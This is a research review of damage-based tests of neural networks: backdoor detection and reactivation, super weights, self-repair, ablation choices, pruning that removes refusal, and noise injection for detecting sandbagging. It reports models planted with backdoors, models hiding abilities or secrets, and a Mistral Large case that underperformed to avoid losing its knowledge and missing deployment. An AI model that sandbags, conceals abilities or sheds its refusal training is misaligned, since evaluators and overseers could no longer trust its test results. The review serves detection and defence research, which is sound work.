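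### Unusually confident answers in language models

In language models, a backdoor's output may be recognizable without damaging the model. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters produce a fixed piece of text, such as a computer command. When triggered, the models gave almost every token of this text a probability above 99%. Ordinary answers usually contain points where several continuations are plausible and the top probability falls. ConfGuard therefore stops the model when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

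The experiments covered five kinds of trigger, including rare words, a sentence structure and imitations of Shakespeare. For each combination of model and dataset, the average detection rate was between 94% and 99.8%, and the false-positive rate was between 1.4% and 18.6%. The test added almost no time because it uses probabilities that the model calculates anyway.

Wang and colleagues attribute the high confidence to repetition. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the target text and training makes three passes, the model sees that text 3,000 times but each normal answer only three times. ConfGuard may therefore be detecting heavily memorized text, whether or not an attacker planted it. The false-positive rate was highest for a model that they suspect had already trained on that dataset or a similar one. They found few false alarms on examples from the fine-tuning data, but the model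 had seen each of those only three times, which is too few to show what would happen with a famous quotation. ConfGuard would probably also miss a backdoor that made answers worse without repeating a fixed text.

High confidence doesn't necessarily make an answer resistant to damage. OLMo-2 7B, for example, recited passages almost perfectly until Goodfire's curvature edit. Wang and colleagues did not damage their models, so their results don't show how well the backdoors would survive damage.

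### When backdoored networks are fragile

Looking separately at the answers to clean and triggered inputs resolves much of the apparent conflict between these findings and the earlier evidence that backdoored networks are easy to disturb.

| Damage to a backdoored image classifier | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning units that are idle on clean inputs | Little change at first | Often lose the attacker's answer |
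| Searching for the most harmful changes to units | Many move to the target class | Not part of the test |
| Amplifying the later layers | Lose confidence | Mostly keep it |
| Switching off random units | Most change class | Few change class |

Fine-pruning is designed to damage a network without changing its answers on clean images, while adversarial neuron pruning uses damage meant to change them. The same damage can also make a network look fragile or sturdy, depending on whether it is tested on clean or triggered images. If the damage pushes every image toward the backdoor's target class, the network's answers change on clean images but not on triggered ones, which it already assigns to that class.

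Comparing triggered images with clean images of the target class can show whether the trigger itself makes the answer sturdier. In the BadNets network, amplification separated triggered images from clean ones almost perfectly, and clean target-class images almost never kept enough confidence to raise an alarm, so the trigger must have made the answer sturdier. In the WaNet network, most clean target-class images also kept their confidence, so much of the apparent sturdiness came from the class.

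A backdoor's sturdiness also depends on the direction and amount of damage. When Hou and colleagues shrank the parameters instead of amplifying them, the detector found almost no triggered images. When they amplified every batch-normalization layer, the AUC for one backdoor fell to 0.22, meaning its triggered images usually lost more confidence than clean ones.

### Removed backdoors that return

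When pruning reduces attack success to almost zero, the original trigger no longer works on the network in its current state, but the network may still contain much of what it learned about the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that dormant backdoors remained in networks that appeared safe after several defenses.

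Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured how easily a removed backdoor comes back. They applied five defenses to backdoored image classifiers, then briefly retrained the networks. On CIFAR-10, they retrained for five passes over 1,000 images, at most ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

The controls were networks that had never had a backdoor and networks that had gone through what Min and colleagues call exact purification, in which a defender who knows the real trigger trains the network on triggered images with correct labels. The table shows average attack success for four backdoors in one CIFAR-10 setup. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are fine-tuning methods, and BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

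| Network | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Across a wider range of setups, attack success recovered to about 82% on average after adversarial neuron pruning and 85% after FST. One exception was the Blend backdoor when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data. With adversarial neuron pruning, its attack success stayed at 0.8% after retuning.

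The comparison with a never-backdoored network matters most, because it shows that the retuning was too slight to plant a new backdoor. The margin is narrow, though. For BadNets, Min and colleagues used five triggered images because ten would have taught a clean network the backdoor too. The test therefore measures how much faster a treated network relearns the backdoor than a clean one learns it. Researchers can use it to compare defenses, but an auditor who doesn't know the real trigger can't run it.

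### Staying too close to the backdoored network

Min and colleagues explain the return by how little the defenses change a network in the directions that matter for the backdoor. They mixed the weights of each backdoored network, W₀, with those of its treated version, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

At t = 0 the mixture is entirely the backdoored network, and at t = 1 it is entirely the treated one. After exact purification, attack success stayed at 2% or less until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the other defenses, it typically rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. Those defenses seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, when a little training can still restore the backdoor.

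Their remedy, path-aware minimization, pushes the network further away. It uses clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled. At each training step, it calculates the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored network:

W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

where W holds the current weights and ρ is the distance moved toward W₀. It then uses that gradient to update W. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, so the gradient still gives a reason to move away after the trigger has stopped working at W.

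In the setup shown in the table, this reduced attack success to 2.2%, and retuning raised it only to 4.6%. Backdoors did return after BTI, which trained on the same kind of reconstructed trigger but without the shifted gradient, and this supports the explanation. In other setups, average attack success after retuning ranged from about 1% on CIFAR-100 to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

The remedy lowered clean accuracy by about 2 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 setup and by nearly 5 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues also used a larger ρ for some backdoors than for others. A defender who didn't know the attack couldn't do this. They suggest choosing the largest ρ that keeps clean accuracy above a set level.

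Researchers tested all these defenses on backdoors that worked before treatment. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model, like the image classifier that Yang and colleagues tested, can appear harmless and misbehave only after its user prunes it.

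## Why language models can be fragile in one place and self-repairing in another

In a large language model, deleting a single weight can ruin every ability, while replacing the output of a whole attention layer may hardly change an answer. Both effects make damage tolerance a less reliable sign of how well a model has learned something, because the first makes sound abilities look fragile and the second hides parts that the model normally relies on.

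### A single weight that every ability needs

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama 7B to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they kept that weight and deleted 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. They call such weights super weights and found no more than three in most of the models they examined, and no more than six in any.

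Super weights sit in the last weight matrix of a feed-forward block, usually in an early layer. Each output of that matrix is a sum of many inputs multiplied by weights. If one input x_k and one weight w_jk are both far larger than the others, their product dominates the sum:

y_j ≈ x_k × w_jk

A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so one huge value can persist through most of the model. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes neuron 7890, which responds strongly to the first token of a text and barely to the rest. Its outgoing weights send the signal into a few channels, including channel 2533. Yu and colleagues list the weight connecting neuron 7890 to channel 2533 as the super weight of Llama 2 7B.

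*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already reported huge values in channel 2533 of the same model. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations examined at a time were this large. The largest exceeded 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. Setting the four to zero made perplexity too large to compute, but setting them to their average values left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9%, the same as in the intact model. These activations therefore carry almost no information about the text. They act as a constant that the later layers need, and those layers direct most of their attention to the tokens where it appears.

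The missing constant explains only part of the collapse. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the large activation, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy. Without the super weight, it also gave too much probability to very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

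Deleting a super weight harms both well-learned and memorized answers, so it can't help a tester tell them apart. Goodfire's curvature edit, by contrast, harmed arithmetic far more than logical reasoning. A super weight can also distort a test that uses random damage. If a tester deletes a random 10% of the weights in Llama 7B, the super weight has a 10% chance of being among them. One run in ten would then collapse because of that single deletion, whatever behavior the tester was measuring, and averaging the runs would hide the cause.

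### Which models have this weakness

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed that deleting the weights at the locations Yu and colleagues had published makes five models collapse. In five other models they deleted the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect, and concluded that the weakness isn't universal. However, the super weight in Llama 7B was not its largest weight, so a search by size could have missed others like it. Subramanian and colleagues accept that looking for spikes in the activations may find critical weights that ranking by size misses.

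*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* provides better evidence that models differ, because Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) located the huge activations directly in each model. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
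| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of which models collapse. Phi-4 withstands this damage far better than Mistral 7B, but that doesn't mean it learned its abilities more thoroughly.

The weakness also appears in other designs. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel from LLaDA-8B, which does not generate text strictly from left to right, made it repeat tokens in loops. Removing the largest channel from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy only slightly. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that are pivotal to the model.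 Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for single critical weights in several such models and found them only in Qwen3-MoE. Wesel suggests that training the model to spread work evenly across experts usually prevents any one weight from becoming essential, but the test was small, was published on a company blog, and did not isolate the cause.

How badly a model seems to have failed depends on the test. Deleting two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The damaged model could no longer write sensible text but could often still rank the right option above the three wrong ones. Wesel saw the same pattern in Qwen3-MoE, which produced nonsense in conversation but still scored above chance on a multiple-choice exam.

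### Layers that compensate for a missing one

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied the opposite problem in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that it could complete with a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score, or logit, of the model's chosen answer. (The model converts logits into probabilities.) They then replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how far the logit fell.

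McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the score of the leading answer by less than the layer's direct effect. Without compensation, the drop would be at least as large as that effect, and larger if later layers also used the layer's output. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers named the effect after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off.

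The compensation was also fairly predictable in places. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation for its removal explained 92% of the variation between prompts. This close fit does not mean the compensation was complete.

Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that some components occasionally fail during ordinary training, which would have a similar effect. The prompts asked for particular facts, which a model has to learn from its training text, so an answer can survive the loss of a layer without depending on a general rule.

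### How complete the repair is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they removed single attention heads. They used ordinary training text and models from several families, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

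Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was almost none, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, there was no clear relationship between how much the head contributed and how much removing it hurt performance.

Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the running total by a scaling factor, S, that reflects the total's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the new factor, S′, is smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more:

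change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented case, the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

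Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add. If a head adds 1.0 and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron may stop subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last feed-forward layer often made up for 10% or more of a head's contribution. But different neurons did this on different prompts, so an investigator can't find the repairing neurons once and switch them off.

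This kind of cancellation also happens in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighboring layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families, on nearly every token. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is constant cancellation of this sort, which damage merely exposes.

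Counterweights don't account for all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from components other than the removed heads and the heads known to suppress the answer. It also found some repair in another model when the weights of important heads were stored at very low precision, so repair doesn't require removing heads completely.

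All these mechanisms can make a part that matters a great deal in normal use seem dispensable in a damage test. Removing parts in combination can help. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used a task in which GPT-2 small has known backup heads. Removing heads one at a time produced a ranking that separated the backups from other heads with an AUC of only 0.60. The experimenters therefore first removed the heads that normally perform the task, then looked for heads whose removal did more harm than before. Single removals also hid the importance of Qin and colleagues' four critical neurons, although that alone doesn't show which mechanism was responsible.

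### The value that replaces a missing signal

In early image classifiers, setting a unit to zero could give different results from setting it to its average. The choice matters even more in transformers, where experimenters also replace a component's output with its output on another input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), using an average or a value from another input removes information that varies between the inputs but keeps whatever is constant. Zeroing removes the constant part too, which is why it wrecked Llama 2's performance when applied to the model's massive activations, while setting them to their averages did no harm.

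Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a component can harm a model. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input, while spoofing inserts false or incoherent information. For example, if the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and the experimenter replaces a head's output with its output from a prompt about other people, the model may fail because it has received the wrong name, or because its signals now conflict in a way that never occurred in training.

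To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm:

harm = min over a of the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. On prompts like the one above, they tested the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as values from other prompts. So at least 89% of the apparent importance of that component under zeroing came from the inserted value, not from lost information.

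Replacing a component's output with the best constant would make Llama 2's massive activations seem almost worthless, because a constant can replace them without harm, even though the model fails if they are set to zero. This method measures how much information about the input a component carries, while zeroing also measures whether the model needs the component's usual level of activity.

No single replacement value always does the most damage. In Qwen2.5-32B, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the outputs of neurons that mattered for language tasks. Accuracy fell by 19.6 points with values from an input that had a different answer, but by only 6.2 points with average values, because the first replacement pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Replacing values with zeros can also make a model look better than it should. *Through the Looking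 Glass* (2026) kept only the components thought to produce a given prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with values from other inputs. Zeroing had also removed the components that normally work against the prediction.

Sometimes it hardly matters whether activations are replaced with zero or with their average. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method and found correlations of 0.988 or more in five families of models whose average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where many averages were far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights with zero or with the average weight of the matrix gave very similar results. A tester who damages activations can check the averages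 first and, if they are far from zero, repeat the test with another replacement value.

### Refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually after the models have acquired most of their other abilities. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that about 3% of the parameters in two Llama 2 chat models were critical for refusal but not for general ability. Removing them reduced the share of harmful test requests the models refused from 100% to less than 10%, with only a slight decline in general ability. Wei and colleagues see this as evidence that the safety training is brittle, and suggest that the size of the critical region could measure how brittle it is.

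A small region is weak evidence of shallow training. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 3% is about 200 million. A model from the same family can lose its command of language when one weight is removed, and that doesn't suggest it learned language superficially. The 3% also leaves out any parameters that refusal shares with other abilities. To refuse sensibly, a model has to interpret a request and detect the harm in it, which probably draws on much of what it learned in training. The 3% may cover only the last step, which turns that detection into a refusal.

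In the same study, Wei and colleagues also froze the critical parameters while training the models further, but this protected refusal only when the training changed the models slightly. They suggest that the new training created routes around the original mechanism. If so, refusal depended on a compact part of the model that the rest could bypass.

Later work has found a different kind of shallowness, in the text of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) summarizes evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and links this to language models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written. A model that starts by refusing then continues to refuse, but one that has begun to comply may not return to refusing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about most current methods. This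 failure is better evidence of shallow learning than a parameter count, because it occurs even in an undamaged model, in situations that the training should have covered.

Some evidence suggests that refusal depends on more than one small switch. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* also cites work that describes refusal as several independent directions in a model's activations. It cites another finding that words of warning often remain among the most likely next tokens while an attack is succeeding, so the model may still detect the harm after it has stopped refusing.

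Shallowness in the text and compactness in the weights also don't always occur together. *ShallowDefend* (2026) proposes a defense that trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The training then affects the whole assessment rather than only the first few words, although it still acts at a small number of positions. A tester can judge the depth of such training better by checking whether the intact model refuses unfamiliar kinds of harmful request and can stop partway through a bad answer than by counting the parameters whose loss disables refusal.

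## Adding noise to expose abilities a model is hiding

Damage can improve a model's performance if part of the model is suppressing an ability. Testers look for this effect when they suspect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Companies and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could seem safer than it is. A developer may instruct or train a model to sandbag, and some models have done it without instructions.

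To study how to detect hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they can verify. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Giving a locked model the password restores its full performance, which shows that it still has the ability.

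### Raising the noise and keeping the best score

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, predicted that random noise in the weights would sometimes disrupt the sandbagging and leave the ability partly intact. They added Gaussian noise to the weights, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and measured accuracy at every step. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent. For locked models and the largest model, they added the noise through small add-on weight matrices (LoRA adapters), which run faster. Each sweep gives an improvement ratio:

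φ = m / b

where b is the accuracy of the undamaged model and m is the best accuracy at any noise level. A full test consists of five sweeps with different noise samples, and the highest of the five ratios counts. The ratio can't fall below 1, because each sweep includes the undamaged model. An honest model will often score slightly above 1 by luck, since the tester keeps the best of about 500 damaged versions.

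The experiments covered Mistral 7B, Mistral Large, three Phi-3 models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek Math 7B. On four of the five benchmarks, the model chooses among fixed answers: MMLU (many academic subjects), AI2 (school science), WMDP (hazardous knowledge) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). On the fifth, the GSM8K collection of school word problems, the model writes out its working. The table gives some of the ratios.

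| Model and benchmark | Cause of the sandbagging | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium, AI2 | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Instructions | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Instructions | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
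| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The honest and sandbagging versions in each row have the same weights and differ only in their prompts. The test therefore compares how one network responds to noise under different prompts, whereas researchers measuring flatness use weight noise to compare the sensitivity of two networks. The locked models, for example, improved little or not at all when the prompt contained the password.

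A single sweep was often enough to distinguish a sandbagging model from its honest version. Tice and colleagues counted how often one sweep of the sandbagging model produced a larger gain than any they had seen in the honest version on the same benchmark. This happened in 82% of sweeps overall, ranging from 61% for Llama 3 8B to 100% for the locked Mistral 7B. Among the benchmarks, the share was lowest on GSM8K, at 58%. If each sweep has a 61% chance of success and the sweeps are independent, five sweeps will all fail only about 1% of the time (0.39⁵ ≈ 0.009).

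In the Mistral Large experiment, the model was told to do its best, not to underperform. But according to a developer's note in its files, if it scored above 5% in arithmetic, it would lose that knowledge and not be deployed. The undamaged model got 66.6% of 30 problems right. Two of the damaged versions got all 30, and their written reasoning did not mention the note. The underperformance depended heavily on wording. When Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase telling the model that its answers were being monitored, the undamaged model returned to full strength.

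The size of a ratio can mislead because it depends on how low the model's accuracy started. Phi-3 medium must have started below 10% on AI2, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so damage that only made the model guess would have produced a ratio above 2.5. Guessing can't explain a ratio of 10, but it could explain some of the smaller ratios on multiple-choice tests. The locked DeepSeek model is better evidence because guessing rarely solves a word problem, although its ratio of 5.00 has a standard error of 1.67.

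No single noise level worked for every model. On MMLU, the most effective level was 0.0012 for Llama 3 8B and 0.0004 for Mistral 7B. Some difference is expected, because Tice and colleagues added noise of the same size to every weight, regardless of the weights' scale. The best score kept improving as they tested more noise samples, up to the 100 they tried, but they found no consistent rule for how many a given model needs.

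### Why suppression might fail first

A simplified calculation shows what the method requires. Suppose a model gets every question wrong while its suppression works. At a given noise level, let a be the probability that the ability survives and s the probability that the suppression survives. If the two fail independently,

expected accuracy = a × (1 − s)

With a = 0.9 and s = 0.3, accuracy rises from 0 to 63%. It still rises to 25% when the ability and its suppression are equally fragile, with a = s = 0.5. The tester also keeps the best noise sample, not the average. An improvement therefore shows that suppression can fail while the ability survives, but not that suppression is generally more fragile than the ability.

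It also doesn't show that suppression depends on only a few weights, which random damage would probably miss. The method works best if suppression depends on many weights with no backup, or if the ability is highly redundant.

Suppression may be fragile because it takes more steps than answering honestly. To give wrong answers deliberately, a model has to recognize that it should underperform, work out the right answer and then avoid it. A reader commenting on Roger's *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* similarly suggested that deception is more complex than truthfulness and so easier to disrupt, but warned that on very complex tasks, the ability might fail long before the deception. Tice and colleagues also expect weaker results on harder tests. The argument fits password-locked models less well, because a model that imitates a weaker one may not need to work out the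 right answer.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked for the suppression inside three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They made the models sandbag on science questions through instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). At each layer, they found the direction v that separates the model's average activations when honest from those when sandbagging. They then changed the activations h at a single layer to

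h + (t − h · v)v

where t is the average honest value along that direction. This changes one number and leaves everything else in h alone. It restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 cases, and the median was 96%.

Tan and colleagues' result suggests why random noise in the activations could be inefficient, although they did not add noise themselves. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers in its running total at each token, so a random change to all of them typically has about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, of its length along any one direction. The rest disturbs other information, possibly including the ability itself. Noise in the weights could be more effective, because many weights may contribute to the signal along that direction.

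Suppression can also be much more widespread. Tan and colleagues trained another 15 locked models with circuit breaking, which pushes activations in many layers away from their original values when the password is missing. Changing one direction in one layer never unlocked these models, and the median recovery was 2%.

### Answer letters and honest damage curves

Multiple-choice tests may make suppression unusually easy to disrupt. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on a weaker model's answers and adjusted the strength of that training to reach chosen scores. When they lowered the score sharply, up to 97% of the new errors were the answer D. Two Llama models favored A instead. In the naturally weaker models used for comparison, no letter accounted for as much as 30% of the errors.

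Most of this effect was a nearly constant boost to one letter's score. Subtracting the boost recovered 52% to 59% of the lost accuracy. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a similar preference for answer positions in models that were only instructed to underperform. If sandbagging consists largely of favoring one letter, noise only has to disrupt that preference to recover accuracy. Success on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that noise would expose hidden abilities in programming or research tasks, where a model can't lower its score by choosing a letter.

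Gan and colleagues also added noise to the undamaged Qwen model, scaling the noise to each group of weights. Accuracy changed by less than a point until the noise reached a certain size, then collapsed. This supports the assumption that noise doesn't substantially improve an honest model. But the ability may fail with little warning, so a tester who raises the noise in large steps could miss the useful range.

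### Tests on better-disguised models

The most demanding test of sandbagging detection so far is a blind exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and another had to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The other three did not sandbag, but some had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer.

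The investigators first examined the models' answers and activations, and classified one of the five correctly. They flagged all three honest models and missed Cedar. When the rules then allowed them to train the models, they classified two correctly. They did not try weight noise during the exercise, so these results don't measure how well it works under blind conditions.

Taylor and colleagues tested noise after they knew which models were sandbagging. They first confirmed that it worked on models instructed to underperform, where the improvement ratio was typically about 2. On Cedar and Oak, the ratio averaged only 1.094 for tasks they were sandbagging and 1.038 for tasks they performed well on. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but individual results varied too much to be reliable.

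The ratios were low partly because these models were hiding less of their ability. Cedar scored 75% on a set of difficult reasoning problems without the password and 90% with it, so recovering the whole difference would give a ratio of only 1.20. But across all the sandbagged tasks, full recovery would have given ratios of about 1.2 to 1.9. On average, noise therefore recovered only a small part of the hidden performance, though it raised Cedar's ratio to 1.25 on two of the tasks.

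Noise also improved performance that training had lowered unintentionally. The training that created Oak had reduced its score on the reasoning problems from 88% to 80%, with or without the password, and noise raised that score. Across models and tasks, the improvement ratio correlated at 0.74 with how far performance had fallen below that of the original Llama model, and the relationship was much the same with and without the password. Improvement under noise seems to indicate that a model can do better, whatever the reason for its underperformance.

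Tice and colleagues argued that the gains from noise were distinctive enough to identify sandbagging without an honest model for comparison. The results for Cedar and Oak contradict this for models that hide their abilities less obviously. A small gain may come from deliberate suppression, or only from careless training that made an ability harder to elicit.

Training on a single correct demonstration worked better than noise. It restored the performance of both sandbagging models on the tasks in question and raised Cedar's score on the reasoning problems from 75% to 92%. But it also raised one honest model's score on difficult science questions from 55% to 65%, so it can mislead a detector in the same way.

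Noise had some effect on longer tasks that require tools, including a hacking exercise, but the results were more erratic than on ordinary questions. The main difficulty with these tasks is the amount of computation, because each noise level and sample requires another run of the whole task. Taylor and Bloom call the method "surprisingly computationally intensive" in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They also point out that their locked models probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging. A model that reasons about when to underperform might be easier to detect, or it might adapt to resist the tests.

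Greenblatt and colleagues note that an ability hidden by a password lock may also be easier to recover than one that became hidden in some other way, because the training teaches a locked model to perform well when it sees the password.

### Noise in the activations

Roger instructed Qwen2.5-7B to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who can't count, then added random noise to its activations at one early layer. The noise clearly improved the model's accuracy when it had to answer immediately. The improvement was only moderate when the model could reason step by step first, partly because such reasoning already tended to override the instruction.

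Activation noise helped much less on a password-locked mathematics model. Roger used 32 competition-style problems and found no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the best of 100 noise vectors gave a small improvement. Using the noise to find good answers for further training didn't help. Tice and colleagues improved a locked DeepSeek model on word problems, which were easier, and used a different kind of noise, so the two results don't directly conflict.

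A deliberate search can find more effective changes than random noise. In a comment on Roger's post, a researcher reported using an algorithm to find a vector that raised a locked DeepSeek model's score on such problems from 3% to 23%.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested activation noise on models that hide information rather than ability. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B to conceal a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender, and gave the models' answers to a smaller model that tried to guess the secret. Noise was largely ineffective, and the slight gain it produced came mainly from less coherent answers that happened to contain clues, such as gendered emojis.

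Starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is:", revealed the instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. This worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that token. Adding activation noise to the method noticeably improved the success rate for the secret word.

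## Auditing a large model when the hidden behavior is unknown

In most experiments with backdoors or hidden abilities, the researchers planted the behavior and knew how to produce it. An auditor who receives a finished language model has only its weights and perhaps a suspicion that it hides some behavior. The auditor can use a damage test to examine a behavior the model already shows, but not to find one that nobody has managed to produce.

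### Steps in a damage audit

No standard procedure seems to exist for such an audit, but the earlier experiments suggest starting with a list of behaviors, each with its own set of prompts and scoring rule. The list might include refusing harmful requests, writing secure code and answering questions about a particular politician.

The auditor then needs to choose both random and targeted damage, since the two can rank behaviors differently. The auditor also has to repeat the random damage many times because of super weights, and remove some parts in combination because of self-repair.

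The resulting curves mean little without reference curves from clean models of the same design, size and training. Even then, a suspect model may be more fragile than its references in every respect. The auditor can allow for this by comparing the suspected behavior with an ordinary one of similar difficulty:

D = (A_s − A_o) in the suspect model − (A_s − A_o) in the clean models

where A_s is the area under the damage curve for the suspected behavior and A_o is the area for the ordinary one. Suppose the areas are 0.40 and 0.60 in the suspect model and average 0.55 and 0.65 in the clean ones. The suspected behavior is 0.20 more fragile than the ordinary one in the suspect model, but it is 0.10 more fragile in clean models too, so D is −0.10.

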